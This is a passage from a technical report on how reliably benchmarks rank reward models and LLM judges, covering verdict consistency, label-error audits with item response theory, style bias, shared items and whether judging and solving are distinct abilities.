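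Estimates from other studies vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. Norman and colleagues' judges averaged a much higher 0.94 on the same benchmark, perhaps because they ran with no randomness. In earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts with no randomness but as few as 70% when randomness was added. The choice of judges may also explain part of the difference.

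Even with randomness set to zero, swapping the order of the responses can change a judge's verdict. The median judge tested by Norman and colleagues changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, even though JudgeBench's items are harder.

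These changes have little effect on rankings of judges with very different abilities. If 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on 350 items varied at random, its score would have a standard error of at most 1.8 points between runs. That could reorder judges with similar scores, but the standard deviation among the 21 judges is much larger, at 9.8 points. Random verdicts also pull a judge's score towards chance on every run, which is a lasting weakness that a good benchmark should detect.

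Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal why a judge is inconsistent. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate sensitivity to wording from a more basic inability to tell good responses from bad. They have a judge rate the same responses with four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms. A statistical model then estimates the underlying quality of each response. Reliability in this model is

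variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average uncertainty)

Choi and colleagues treat reliability values above 0.7 as acceptable. If the judge meets that threshold but its ratings behave differently across versions of the prompt, the wording is the main problem. If its reliability is low, changing the prompt is unlikely to be enough.

### Finding wrong labels

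All these estimates depend on the answer key being correct. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for errors in the key. They collected answers from 114 models, including six dedicated reward models, on 20,986 items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three factual multiple-choice benchmarks. The audit did not cover PPE or RMB.

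Item response theory estimates each model's ability and each item's properties together from the pattern of answers. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item:

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, usually by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. The ceiling should be close to 1 if the label is correct and close to 0 if it is wrong, because stronger models should match a wrong label less often.

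For example, on a pair with c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, a weak model of ability −1 matches a correct label (d = 1) 56% of the time, and a strong model of ability 1 matches it 94% of the time. If the label is wrong (d = 0), the weak model matches it 44% of the time and the strong model 6%. Difficult pairs and wrongly labelled pairs can both have low average accuracy, but only a wrong label makes the strong model match the label less often than the weak one.

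Land and Bikel first removed 1,822 uninformative items, most of which every ordinary language model had answered the same way. They estimated the models' abilities from the items that broadly agreed with the overall ranking, so that bad labels would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each remaining item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fitted the answers better, they flagged the item. They ranked the flagged items from most to least suspicious by how much better d = 0 fitted.

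This flagged 874 of the 19,164 fitted items (about 5%). To check the results, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and classify each label as correct, wrong or subjective. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong labels. Of all the flagged items, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A simpler method, counting how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, reached 91.5% in the top 200. Most of the evidence therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the label.

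Flagged items were much more common in some sections than in others:

| Section | Flagged items | Share of fitted items |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Chat-Hard | 112 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 23 | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14 | 14% |
| RewardBench, chat | 26 | 13% |
| RM-Bench, Code-Hard | 69 | 12% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 13 | 9% |
| RM-Bench, Math-Hard | 35 | 3% |
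| RewardBench, reasoning | 4 | under 1% |

Land and Bikel also read every item above a higher threshold of suspicion, except the graduate-level science questions. In one RewardBench item, the response labelled as better claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Another item, from JudgeBench, was about how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the MMLU-Pro answer key has 198.7. JudgeBench copied the error, so both responses in the pair are wrong, including the one labelled correct.

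The flagged items are candidates for human review, since a flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Strong models can share a mistake, and GPT-5.4 may share it too. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out errors common to all strong models. The test also flagged six graduate-level science questions whose labels Land and Bikel presumed correct. On such questions, weak models may guess while stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a bad label. Many of the 114 models also have similar training data, so they are not fully independent.

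### Random and systematic label errors

The effect of wrong labels on a ranking depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose 10% of the labels on a pairwise benchmark are wrong at random. A model that picks the better response 90% of the time then scores 82%, and one that picks it 70% of the time scores 66%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, which lowers reliability, but the better model still tends to rank higher. More items would reduce the remaining noise.

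Systematic labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 20% of the labels wrongly favour short responses. Model A picks the better response 90% of the time, whether the label is correct or not, so it matches 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Model B prefers short responses, and matches 80% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. A scores 74% and B scores 78%, although A is the better judge of quality. Adding more items built the same way would make B more likely to rank first.

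The reliability formula cannot detect this problem. Model B's tendency to score short responses higher would help it on any new set of items with the same flaw, so the formula counts that advantage as a stable difference between models. A benchmark can therefore have a reliability of 0.99 even if its answer key is biased.

Many of the errors that Land and Bikel found look systematic. They most often trace these errors to mechanical rules for building items, such as RM-Bench's style templates, and also to mistakes copied unchanged from source datasets. Errors in items with two equally good answers are closer to random.

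Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the disagreement between RewardBench and PPE Preference. Land and Bikel flagged about 4% of the fitted RewardBench items, or about 7% if its four sections count equally. Even if one reward model matched the flagged labels 40 percentage points more often than another, this would give it an advantage of less than three points on RewardBench, where the 24 models' scores span more than 14 points.

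### What the audit found about reward models

Land and Bikel held the item properties fixed, re-estimated each model's ability on each section, and compared it with that model's average. The six reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety items in RM-Bench, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across models.

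Land and Bikel conclude that reward models specialise in stylistic preference over factual knowledge. The unfamiliar format may also contribute to the models' weakness on multiple-choice questions. They had to score each option as if it were a chatbot's reply, and a bare number or phrase looks little like the responses in their training data. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from a lack of knowledge.

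Skywork-Reward-V2, in an 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. A model that always recognised the better response would agree with very few of them.

Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The first is accidental contamination, since the Skywork team drew on a pool of 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks share some of those sources. The second is over-optimisation, in which developers choose training data and model versions partly by their public benchmark scores. Land and Bikel could not examine the training data, and they note that a model might share a benchmark's labelling habits for other reasons. They therefore treat the 78% as a reason to investigate rather than proof of either explanation.

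Liu and colleagues tried to limit contamination by removing any training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They then ran stricter checks that also covered the responses. This makes direct copying less likely, but such filters can miss reworded items and do nothing about over-optimisation.

The flagged labels account for only a small part of the Skywork model's lead. They make up about 6% of the RM-Bench items in the audit, so a 40-percentage-point advantage on them would add a little over two points to the model's score. Even the weaker of its two 8-billion-parameter Llama versions scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, 17 points above the best of the 24 earlier models. But if contamination or over-optimisation also raised its accuracy on correctly labelled items, the total effect would be larger, and agreement with wrong labels cannot show how much larger.

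## How much comes from the way a benchmark is built

Even with accurate labels and plenty of items, two benchmarks can rank reward models differently because their designers built the items differently. RM-Bench makes part of this effect measurable by presenting the same answers in several styles, which changes part of the method (length and formatting) while keeping the trait (spotting an error) fixed.

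### The same answers in three styles

GPT-4o wrote most of the responses in RM-Bench as detailed text with headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, then had it strip out the formatting and, as a further step, summarise the plain text into a concise version. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, which make nine pairs:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
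|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The two responses in a Normal pair match in style. In an Easy pair the correct response has the richer style, and in a Hard pair the wrong response does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that responds only to content should score highly on all three.

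Few older reward models score about as well on Hard pairs as on Easy ones. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI report that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 88.9% on Easy pairs and 42.1% on Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing, while Internlm2-20b-reward scores 79.4% and 62.8%. The Skywork model leads by 9.5 points on Easy pairs and trails by 20.7 points on Hard pairs, although the underlying answers are the same.

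Across the nine older models in those results, Easy and Hard accuracy have a correlation of −0.41, calculated for this report. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.35, so nine models are too few to establish even whether the correlation is negative. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 does worse on Easy pairs (70.5%) than on Normal ones (74.2%), which looks odd, and without that model the correlation is −0.76. Across the 36 models scored in the original RM-Bench paper, the correlation is −0.59, with an interval from −0.77 to −0.32. Many of those models share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

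A simple model of the scores explains how the correlation can be negative. Suppose that when the styles match, the correct response beats the wrong one by an average margin c, measured in standard deviations of that margin across items. Suppose also that a richer style adds s to a response's score. Then

Easy = Φ(c + s), Normal = Φ(c), Hard = Φ(c − s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The Easy and Hard scores are enough to work out c and s:

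| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content (c) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.76 | 0.66 |

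The model predicts the Normal score to within three points for eight of the nine reward models, all but the unusual Skywork one. Easy and Hard accuracy move in opposite directions because these eight differ more in their preference for rich style (standard deviation 0.21) than in their ability to recognise correct content (0.09).

The overall RM-Bench average mostly hides this. With no style preference, the Gemma-based Skywork model would average 69.5% under the formula. With its actual preference it averages 66.8%, because it regains on Easy pairs most of what it loses on Hard ones. An average can also rise while style bias gets worse. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) gave a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, a new scoring layer that combines several summaries of a response. With the same training data, the model's RM-Bench average was 59.8% with the new layer and 58.0% with a standard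 one, but its Hard accuracy was 21.1% instead of 34.7%. The new layer raised Hard accuracy by eight or nine points on two Qwen3 models, so the side effect depends on the base model.

### Style as contamination and as a trait

If RM-Bench is a test of correctness, a preference for formatting distorts its scores, by an amount that depends on arbitrary choices. In the chat section, concise responses average 40 tokens (words or word pieces), while formatted wrong responses average 489. In the mathematics section, the averages are 321 and 720. A Hard pair in chat can therefore consist of one correct sentence and a long, informative answer with a single planted mistake, and some users would reasonably prefer the long answer. Land and Bikel's audit also flagged a larger share of labels in Chat-Hard than anywhere else.

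But style preference also behaves like a stable trait that reward models learn from their training data. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models built on the same base model, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored 87.0% on Easy pairs and 15.5% on Hard pairs, whereas the one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored 69.2% and 49.7%.

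The preference for style also carries over between subjects, at least in part. Across the 36 models, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy in chat correlates at 0.53 with the same gap in mathematics (interval 0.25 to 0.73, calculated for this report). This is further evidence that style preference is a trait of the model, but there are clear exceptions. Internlm2-20b-reward, for example, scores 92.4% on Easy pairs and 23.7% on Hard pairs in chat, but scores slightly better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones in mathematics.

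Developers have reason to measure this trait because a language model trained with a style-biased reward model may learn the bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Hard accuracy on its own as a test of bias. But Hard accuracy depends on c − s, so a reward model can raise it either by recognising errors better or by preferring plain text. One DPO model in the RM-Bench paper has the highest Hard accuracy of all 36 models, 69.6%, but only 53.6% accuracy on Easy pairs. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy separates style from content better than either score alone.

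Style may also account for some of the disagreement between other benchmarks. Among the eight of the nine older models that have scores on all seven benchmarks, Hard accuracy correlates at −0.75 with RewardBench, −0.82 with RewardBench 2, −0.62 with PPE Preference and −0.59 with RMB, but at −0.23 with JudgeBench and 0.08 with PPE Correctness. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness pair responses that the same language model wrote to the same question, so the responses differ less in style. With eight models, only correlations beyond about 0.71 in either direction are distinguishable from zero, so this pattern needs testing in a larger study.

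### Where the labels come from

Labels can be predictable from style even when they come from a program that checks answers and ignores style. Frick and colleagues argue that such checking keeps PPE Correctness free of stylistic bias, but their length-only baseline scored 46% overall and only 31% on coding problems. If this baseline always picks the longer response, then always picking the shorter one would score about 69% on those problems. Only one of the 15 reward models and judge set-ups in their comparison did better, with 74%. A reward model that favours short code would therefore appear to be good at recognising correct code.

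Labels from language models depend on which model supplies them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both checked the factuality items in RewardBench 2 and disagreed on about 30% of them, which Malik and colleagues then dropped. A benchmark with only one labeller would have kept such items, and reward models that had learned that labeller's habits would have scored higher on them.

Human labels depend on the information and tools annotators have. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gave the same annotators three comparable sets of preference pairs to label. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, training on their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what the user was looking for, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. These were training labels, but quick votes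 on Chatbot Arena differ from the verified pairs in RewardBench in a similar way.

Scores also depend on where the wrong responses come from. Malik and colleagues found that reward models have more trouble with mistakes that language models make naturally than with mistakes they are told to make. The chat section of RM-Bench relies on planted errors, so a high score there may partly reflect skill at spotting them. None of these comparisons changes the label source while keeping the responses fixed, so they can't show how much the label source alone would change a ranking.

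### Pairs, lists and scoring rules

Moving from pairs to lists of four responses makes a benchmark harder and widens the gaps between strong models. Suppose a reward model's scores for correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width. If the curves are one standard deviation apart, the model scores the correct response highest in 76% of pairs but only 55% of lists of four. For a second model whose curves are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 82%. The gap between the two models grows from 16 percentage points to 27, but their order stays the same.

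The ranking of reward models can change if some are more prone than others to rare but very large overestimates. The published scores do not isolate this effect of format, because RewardBench 2 also uses different prompts and responses from RewardBench. Splitting each best-of-four item into three pairs and scoring the same reward models both ways would isolate it.

Testing judges also involves a choice between ranking and rating. Malik and colleagues either showed a judge all four responses and asked for the best, or had it rate each response separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a correct response that tied for first earned partial credit. The published table reports each judge's result from whichever method suited it better. This is fair to the judges, but neighbouring rows can come from different tests.

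The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Frick and colleagues ran the same judges on PPE Correctness with two prompts, one from the Arena-Hard benchmark and one from AlpacaEval:

| Judge | Arena-Hard prompt | AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 59% |

Ranked with the nine reward models in the same table, Claude 3.5 would come second with the first prompt and ninth with the second. Its scores differed between the two prompts by 23 points on mathematics but by only one or two on coding and instruction following. Prompts can also change the criteria a judge is supposed to apply. A rating prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists depth, creativity and level of detail alongside accuracy. A judge that follows it may rightly prefer a detailed answer with a small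 mistake to a bare correct one, and a benchmark of correctness would mark that as an error.

Designers also handle position bias differently. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) runs each pair in both orders and averages the two results, whereas JudgeBench gives credit only if the judge is right in both. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. If each of those verdicts was right in one order and wrong in the other, the model would score 19 points higher under the averaging rule. The choice of rule does not affect discriminative reward models, so it raises or lowers judges' scores relative to theirs.

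Some scoring conventions are specific to reward models. When Liu and colleagues scored four DPO models without the usual comparison with the starting model, each lost 6 to 14 points on RM-Bench, and two swapped places in the ranking.

Even the way scores are averaged can matter. Internlm2-20b-reward scores 50.7% on Hard pairs in the original RM-Bench paper and 62.8% in the Skywork paper. Its overall averages are 68.3% and 72.1%. The original paper weights the four subject areas equally. Weighting them by number of prompts would raise the 68.3% to about 71.3%, so different weights likely explain most of the gap between the overall averages.

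### Rewording the items

If a benchmark measures the quality of responses, small edits that leave the better response better should not change the scores much. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of such edits to RewardBench. Some are natural, such as paraphrases and typos, while others are artificial, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks or adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code. The paper tested seven discriminative reward models and three judges, all near the top of RewardBench.

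Accuracy fell for both large and small models, in some cases to below chance. The discriminative model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. That count somewhat overstates how much the rankings changed, because when the top models have similar accuracy, a small shift is enough to change which one ranks first.

In all of RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct response puts the final answer in a box, and the wrong response puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore score perfectly on these items by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy dropped from above 95% to as low as 73%. Part of the models' mathematics score therefore came from this formatting difference in the source data. They were not relying on the box alone, since they still scored well above chance after the swap.

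Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models from the same starting point. The standard one learned from ordinary ratings. For the robust one, they added a penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase got different scores. The average accuracies were:

| RewardBench section | Standard, original items | Robust, original items | Standard, changed items | Robust, changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
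| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher than the robust model in every section on the original items, but the robust model scores higher in three of the four sections on the changed items. Most of the standard model's losses come from the artificial changes, since paraphrasing alone lowered its score by only 5 to 12 points. Few users write "bad" after each line of code, so the changed items are not necessarily a better guide to ordinary use. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning, because a language model wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number.

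Designers can check for such flaws before publishing a benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone. None exceeded 65% accuracy, which rules out style as the main cue but is still well above chance.

### Who wrote the responses

Reward models seem to somewhat favor text written by the language model they are built on. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so they converted the scores to ranks within each prompt and averaged the ranks. Each family of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or a close relative, higher than the other families did.

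Response quality does not explain the preference, since all the reward models were given the same responses. The preference also held when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. They describe it as slight but statistically significant.

A reward model's slight preference for responses from its own family can still change a ranking if different models wrote the correct and wrong responses. In an invented example, two equally good reward models are built on Llama and Qwen. Each wins 70% of pairs in general, 75% when its own family wrote only the correct response, and 65% when its own family wrote only the wrong one. Llama wrote the correct response and Qwen the wrong one in half of the benchmark's items, the reverse was true in a tenth, and other models wrote the rest. The Llama-based reward model scores 0.5 × 75 + 0.1 × 65 + 0.4 × 70 = 72% and the Qwen-based one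 scores 68%, a gap that comes entirely from which models wrote the responses.

The problem mostly disappears when the same language model writes both responses, as in JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. RM-Bench does this too, except for 284 prompts that a model should refuse. For those prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers, which puts Llama-based reward models at a small disadvantage.

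RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models, so its results depend less on any one of them. For its factuality items, Malik and colleagues compared versions in which one model produced all four responses with versions that mixed models. Reward models' scores on the two kinds of version correlated above 0.85, which suggests that mixing models has a modest effect on rankings. None of the 20 is a Gemma model, so a bias toward its own family's text probably does not explain why QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for first place on the benchmark.

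### Shared prompts and reused items

Benchmark design can also make rankings agree when they otherwise would not. Several of the seven benchmarks take prompts from the same places. The last column of this table repeats the correlations across the 24 earlier reward models:

| Shared source | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | RM-Bench and PPE Correctness | 0.61 |
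| MMLU-Pro exam questions | JudgeBench and PPE Correctness | 0.58 |
| RewardBench's pool of prompts | RewardBench and RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | RMB and RewardBench 2 | 0.16 |

If two benchmarks contain some of the same items, a reward model that happens to do well on those items gains on both. For two benchmarks of equal length with a share f of their items in common,

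observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂) + f × √((1 − reliability₁) × (1 − reliability₂))

The second term is the agreement that comes from overlap alone. When the benchmarks share a quarter of their items, it adds 0.10 to the correlation if their reliabilities are 0.6, but only 0.005 if they are 0.98. Reused items are therefore mainly a concern for noisy benchmarks such as JudgeBench. The term is even smaller when benchmarks share only the prompts and have different responses, as RewardBench and RM-Bench do.

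Adding more items to a benchmark does not remove the effect of shared training data. If a developer trains a reward model on solutions to MATH problems, its scores may rise on both RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. The two results would then seem to confirm each other, although both would reflect the model's familiarity with the same problems. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid this in RewardBench 2 by taking about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations and checking every prompt against twenty widely used evaluation sets.

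Overlap does not explain why the two closest pairs among the seven benchmarks agree. RewardBench 2 agrees with RewardBench although it uses new prompts, and PPE Preference agrees with RMB although one takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena and the other from WildChat.

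## Whether the benchmarks measure different abilities

Noise is too small to explain most of the disagreement between reward model benchmarks, and benchmark design may explain some of the rest. The benchmarks may also disagree because they test different abilities, and a reward model may have one without the others. For example, it might be good at spotting a wrong sum but bad at spotting an answer to the wrong question.

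### One general factor or several

Factor analysis can also estimate how many hidden qualities, or factors, a set of tests shares. If one factor accounts for most of the variance and raises scores on every test, psychologists call it a general factor.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues ran a factor analysis of language models' scores on a set of cognitive tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ren and colleagues reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A more capable model can therefore score higher on these benchmarks without being safer.

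Newer analyses of ordinary language models find a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the figure is almost 70%, but up to three factors pass a check called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the matching factor in random data of the same size. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), methods that force factors to be unrelated can hide a general factor by spreading the shared variance across several factors.

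The general factor looks weaker among reward models. In the correlation matrix for the 24 earlier reward models, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for about 50% of the variance, and all seven benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The second component accounts for another 25%, with the two RewardBench versions weighted in the opposite direction from PPE Preference and RMB. These figures are rough, because principal components also capture noise and 24 models are too few to establish how many factors there are. The 156 language models probably also differ more in overall ability than the reward models do, which would make their general factor look stronger.

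Safety benchmarks don't fit a single factor either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, the two-factor model scored 0.88 and the three-factor model scored 0.97.

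Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Higher scores on three benchmarks of harmful requests raise refusal strictness, and higher scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, lower it. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65.

The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching fixed strings of text. The researchers say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. The benchmarks' labels are also a poor guide to the factors, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests but groups with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Because the study includes only safety benchmarks, it can't show how much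 the factors overlap with general capability.

### Judging and solving

If judging an answer takes the same ability as producing one, a benchmark for judges is mostly another test of general capability. There is some reason to think the two abilities differ. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to research on human memory suggesting that recalling a name and recognising it in a list depend on related but partly distinct mechanisms.

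Tan and colleagues compared the two abilities directly by having four language models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the response pairs:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
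| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper prints 63.3% for Llama's mathematics solving. That score is impossible on 56 questions, and the paper seems to have swapped it with the reasoning score.)

Overall, models that solve more questions also judge better, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But all four models are better at judging than solving in mathematics, and the reverse is true in coding. Gemini 1.5 Pro solves 64.3% of the coding problems but judges the pairs about as well as a coin toss (25%), perhaps partly because its verdicts changed with the order of the responses. The coding section also has only 42 pairs.

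A larger study suggests that the link between judging and solving depends on problem difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems and check one another's solutions. They estimated each model's solving ability from 64 attempts per problem. They measured its checking ability as the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected.

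At medium difficulty, how well models solved problems correlated above 0.9 with how well they checked solutions. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better checkers, and checking accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%. The models often checked a solution by first working out their own answer. When a model rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

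The difficulty of checking a solution also depended on which model wrote it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Stronger models make fewer obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves, so their errors are harder to find. Two benchmarks with the same questions can therefore require different levels of skill if different models wrote the responses.

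Training experiments can test whether judging and solving are separable by improving one and measuring the other, which correlations alone can't do. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes models trained only to solve problems and models trained only to judge their own solutions. Training on judging improved solving about as much as training on solving did, but training on solving did not bring a matching improvement in judging. Judging therefore seems to require something that training on solving doesn't teach.

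Judging is easier than solving, but this is weaker evidence that they are different abilities. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. A single ability could produce this result if checking requires less of it than solving does.

General capability predicts some kinds of judging better than others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares models' average accuracy on JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and LLMBar (which tests how well models judge instruction following) with their scores on a general capability index that includes no judging tasks. The correlation is 0.96 across 12 models, or 0.89 without three models whose versions differed between the benchmarks and the index. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports no consistent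 link between general capability and accuracy on three datasets for safety judges. Judges may need more than general capability to apply a safety standard, although disagreement over the labels could also weaken the link.

Reward models don't write their own solutions, so they may depend less on the ability to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues note that a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, while Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 40.9% as a judge. They take this as a sign that developers can train a weak model to judge a stronger one. But guessing would score about 50% for the reward model and 25% for the judge, so the reward model is 12 points above chance and the judge is 16 above. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training made the model a better judge. On the coding section, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

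### When two models swap places

RewardBench 2 reports a separate score for each domain. Two models with similar totals, from the table by Malik and colleagues, have very different profiles:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Precise instructions | 61.9% | 46.3% |
| Mathematics | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| Safety | 88.1% | 92.2% |
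| Focus | 80.5% | 96.6% |
| Ties | 81.1 | 67.4 |
| Average | 79.5 | 75.5 |

Gemini leads by 16.6 points on mathematics and trails by 16.1 points on focus, which tests whether a model prefers a response that answers the question asked. Each gap is at least four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which test items were sampled.

Neuropsychologists call this kind of reversal a double dissociation. If one patient can speak but not understand speech, and another has the opposite problem, the two abilities must be at least partly separate. Similarly, if a single ability raised reward models' scores on both mathematics and focus, the model with more of it should do at least as well as the other on both, however difficult each test is.

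A low correlation between two benchmarks is weaker evidence of different abilities than a large reversal in scores, because noise, saturation or a narrow range of models can also cause a low correlation. None of these would make one model lead another by 16 points on one benchmark and trail it by 16 on the other. A single trait could cause such a reversal if it helps on one test and hurts on the other, as a general readiness to refuse does on tests of refusal and over-refusal.

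But even a large reversal can come from differences in format. Gemini can work through a mathematics problem in text before giving a verdict, while the Skywork model produces only a score. Gemini may also lose points on focus because of its prompt or tied ratings. Land and Bikel's finding that reward models do relatively better on preference benchmarks than on factual questions could have a similar cause.

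A cleaner test compares reward models of the same kind. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, separately and together. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best model for each combination of base model and training data:

| Base model | Factuality: Tulu data | Factuality: Skywork data | Factuality: both | Focus: Tulu data | Focus: Skywork data | Focus: both |
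|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% | 71.3% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.6% | 63.2% | 75.2% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.4% | 60.2% | 76.4% | 72.5% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
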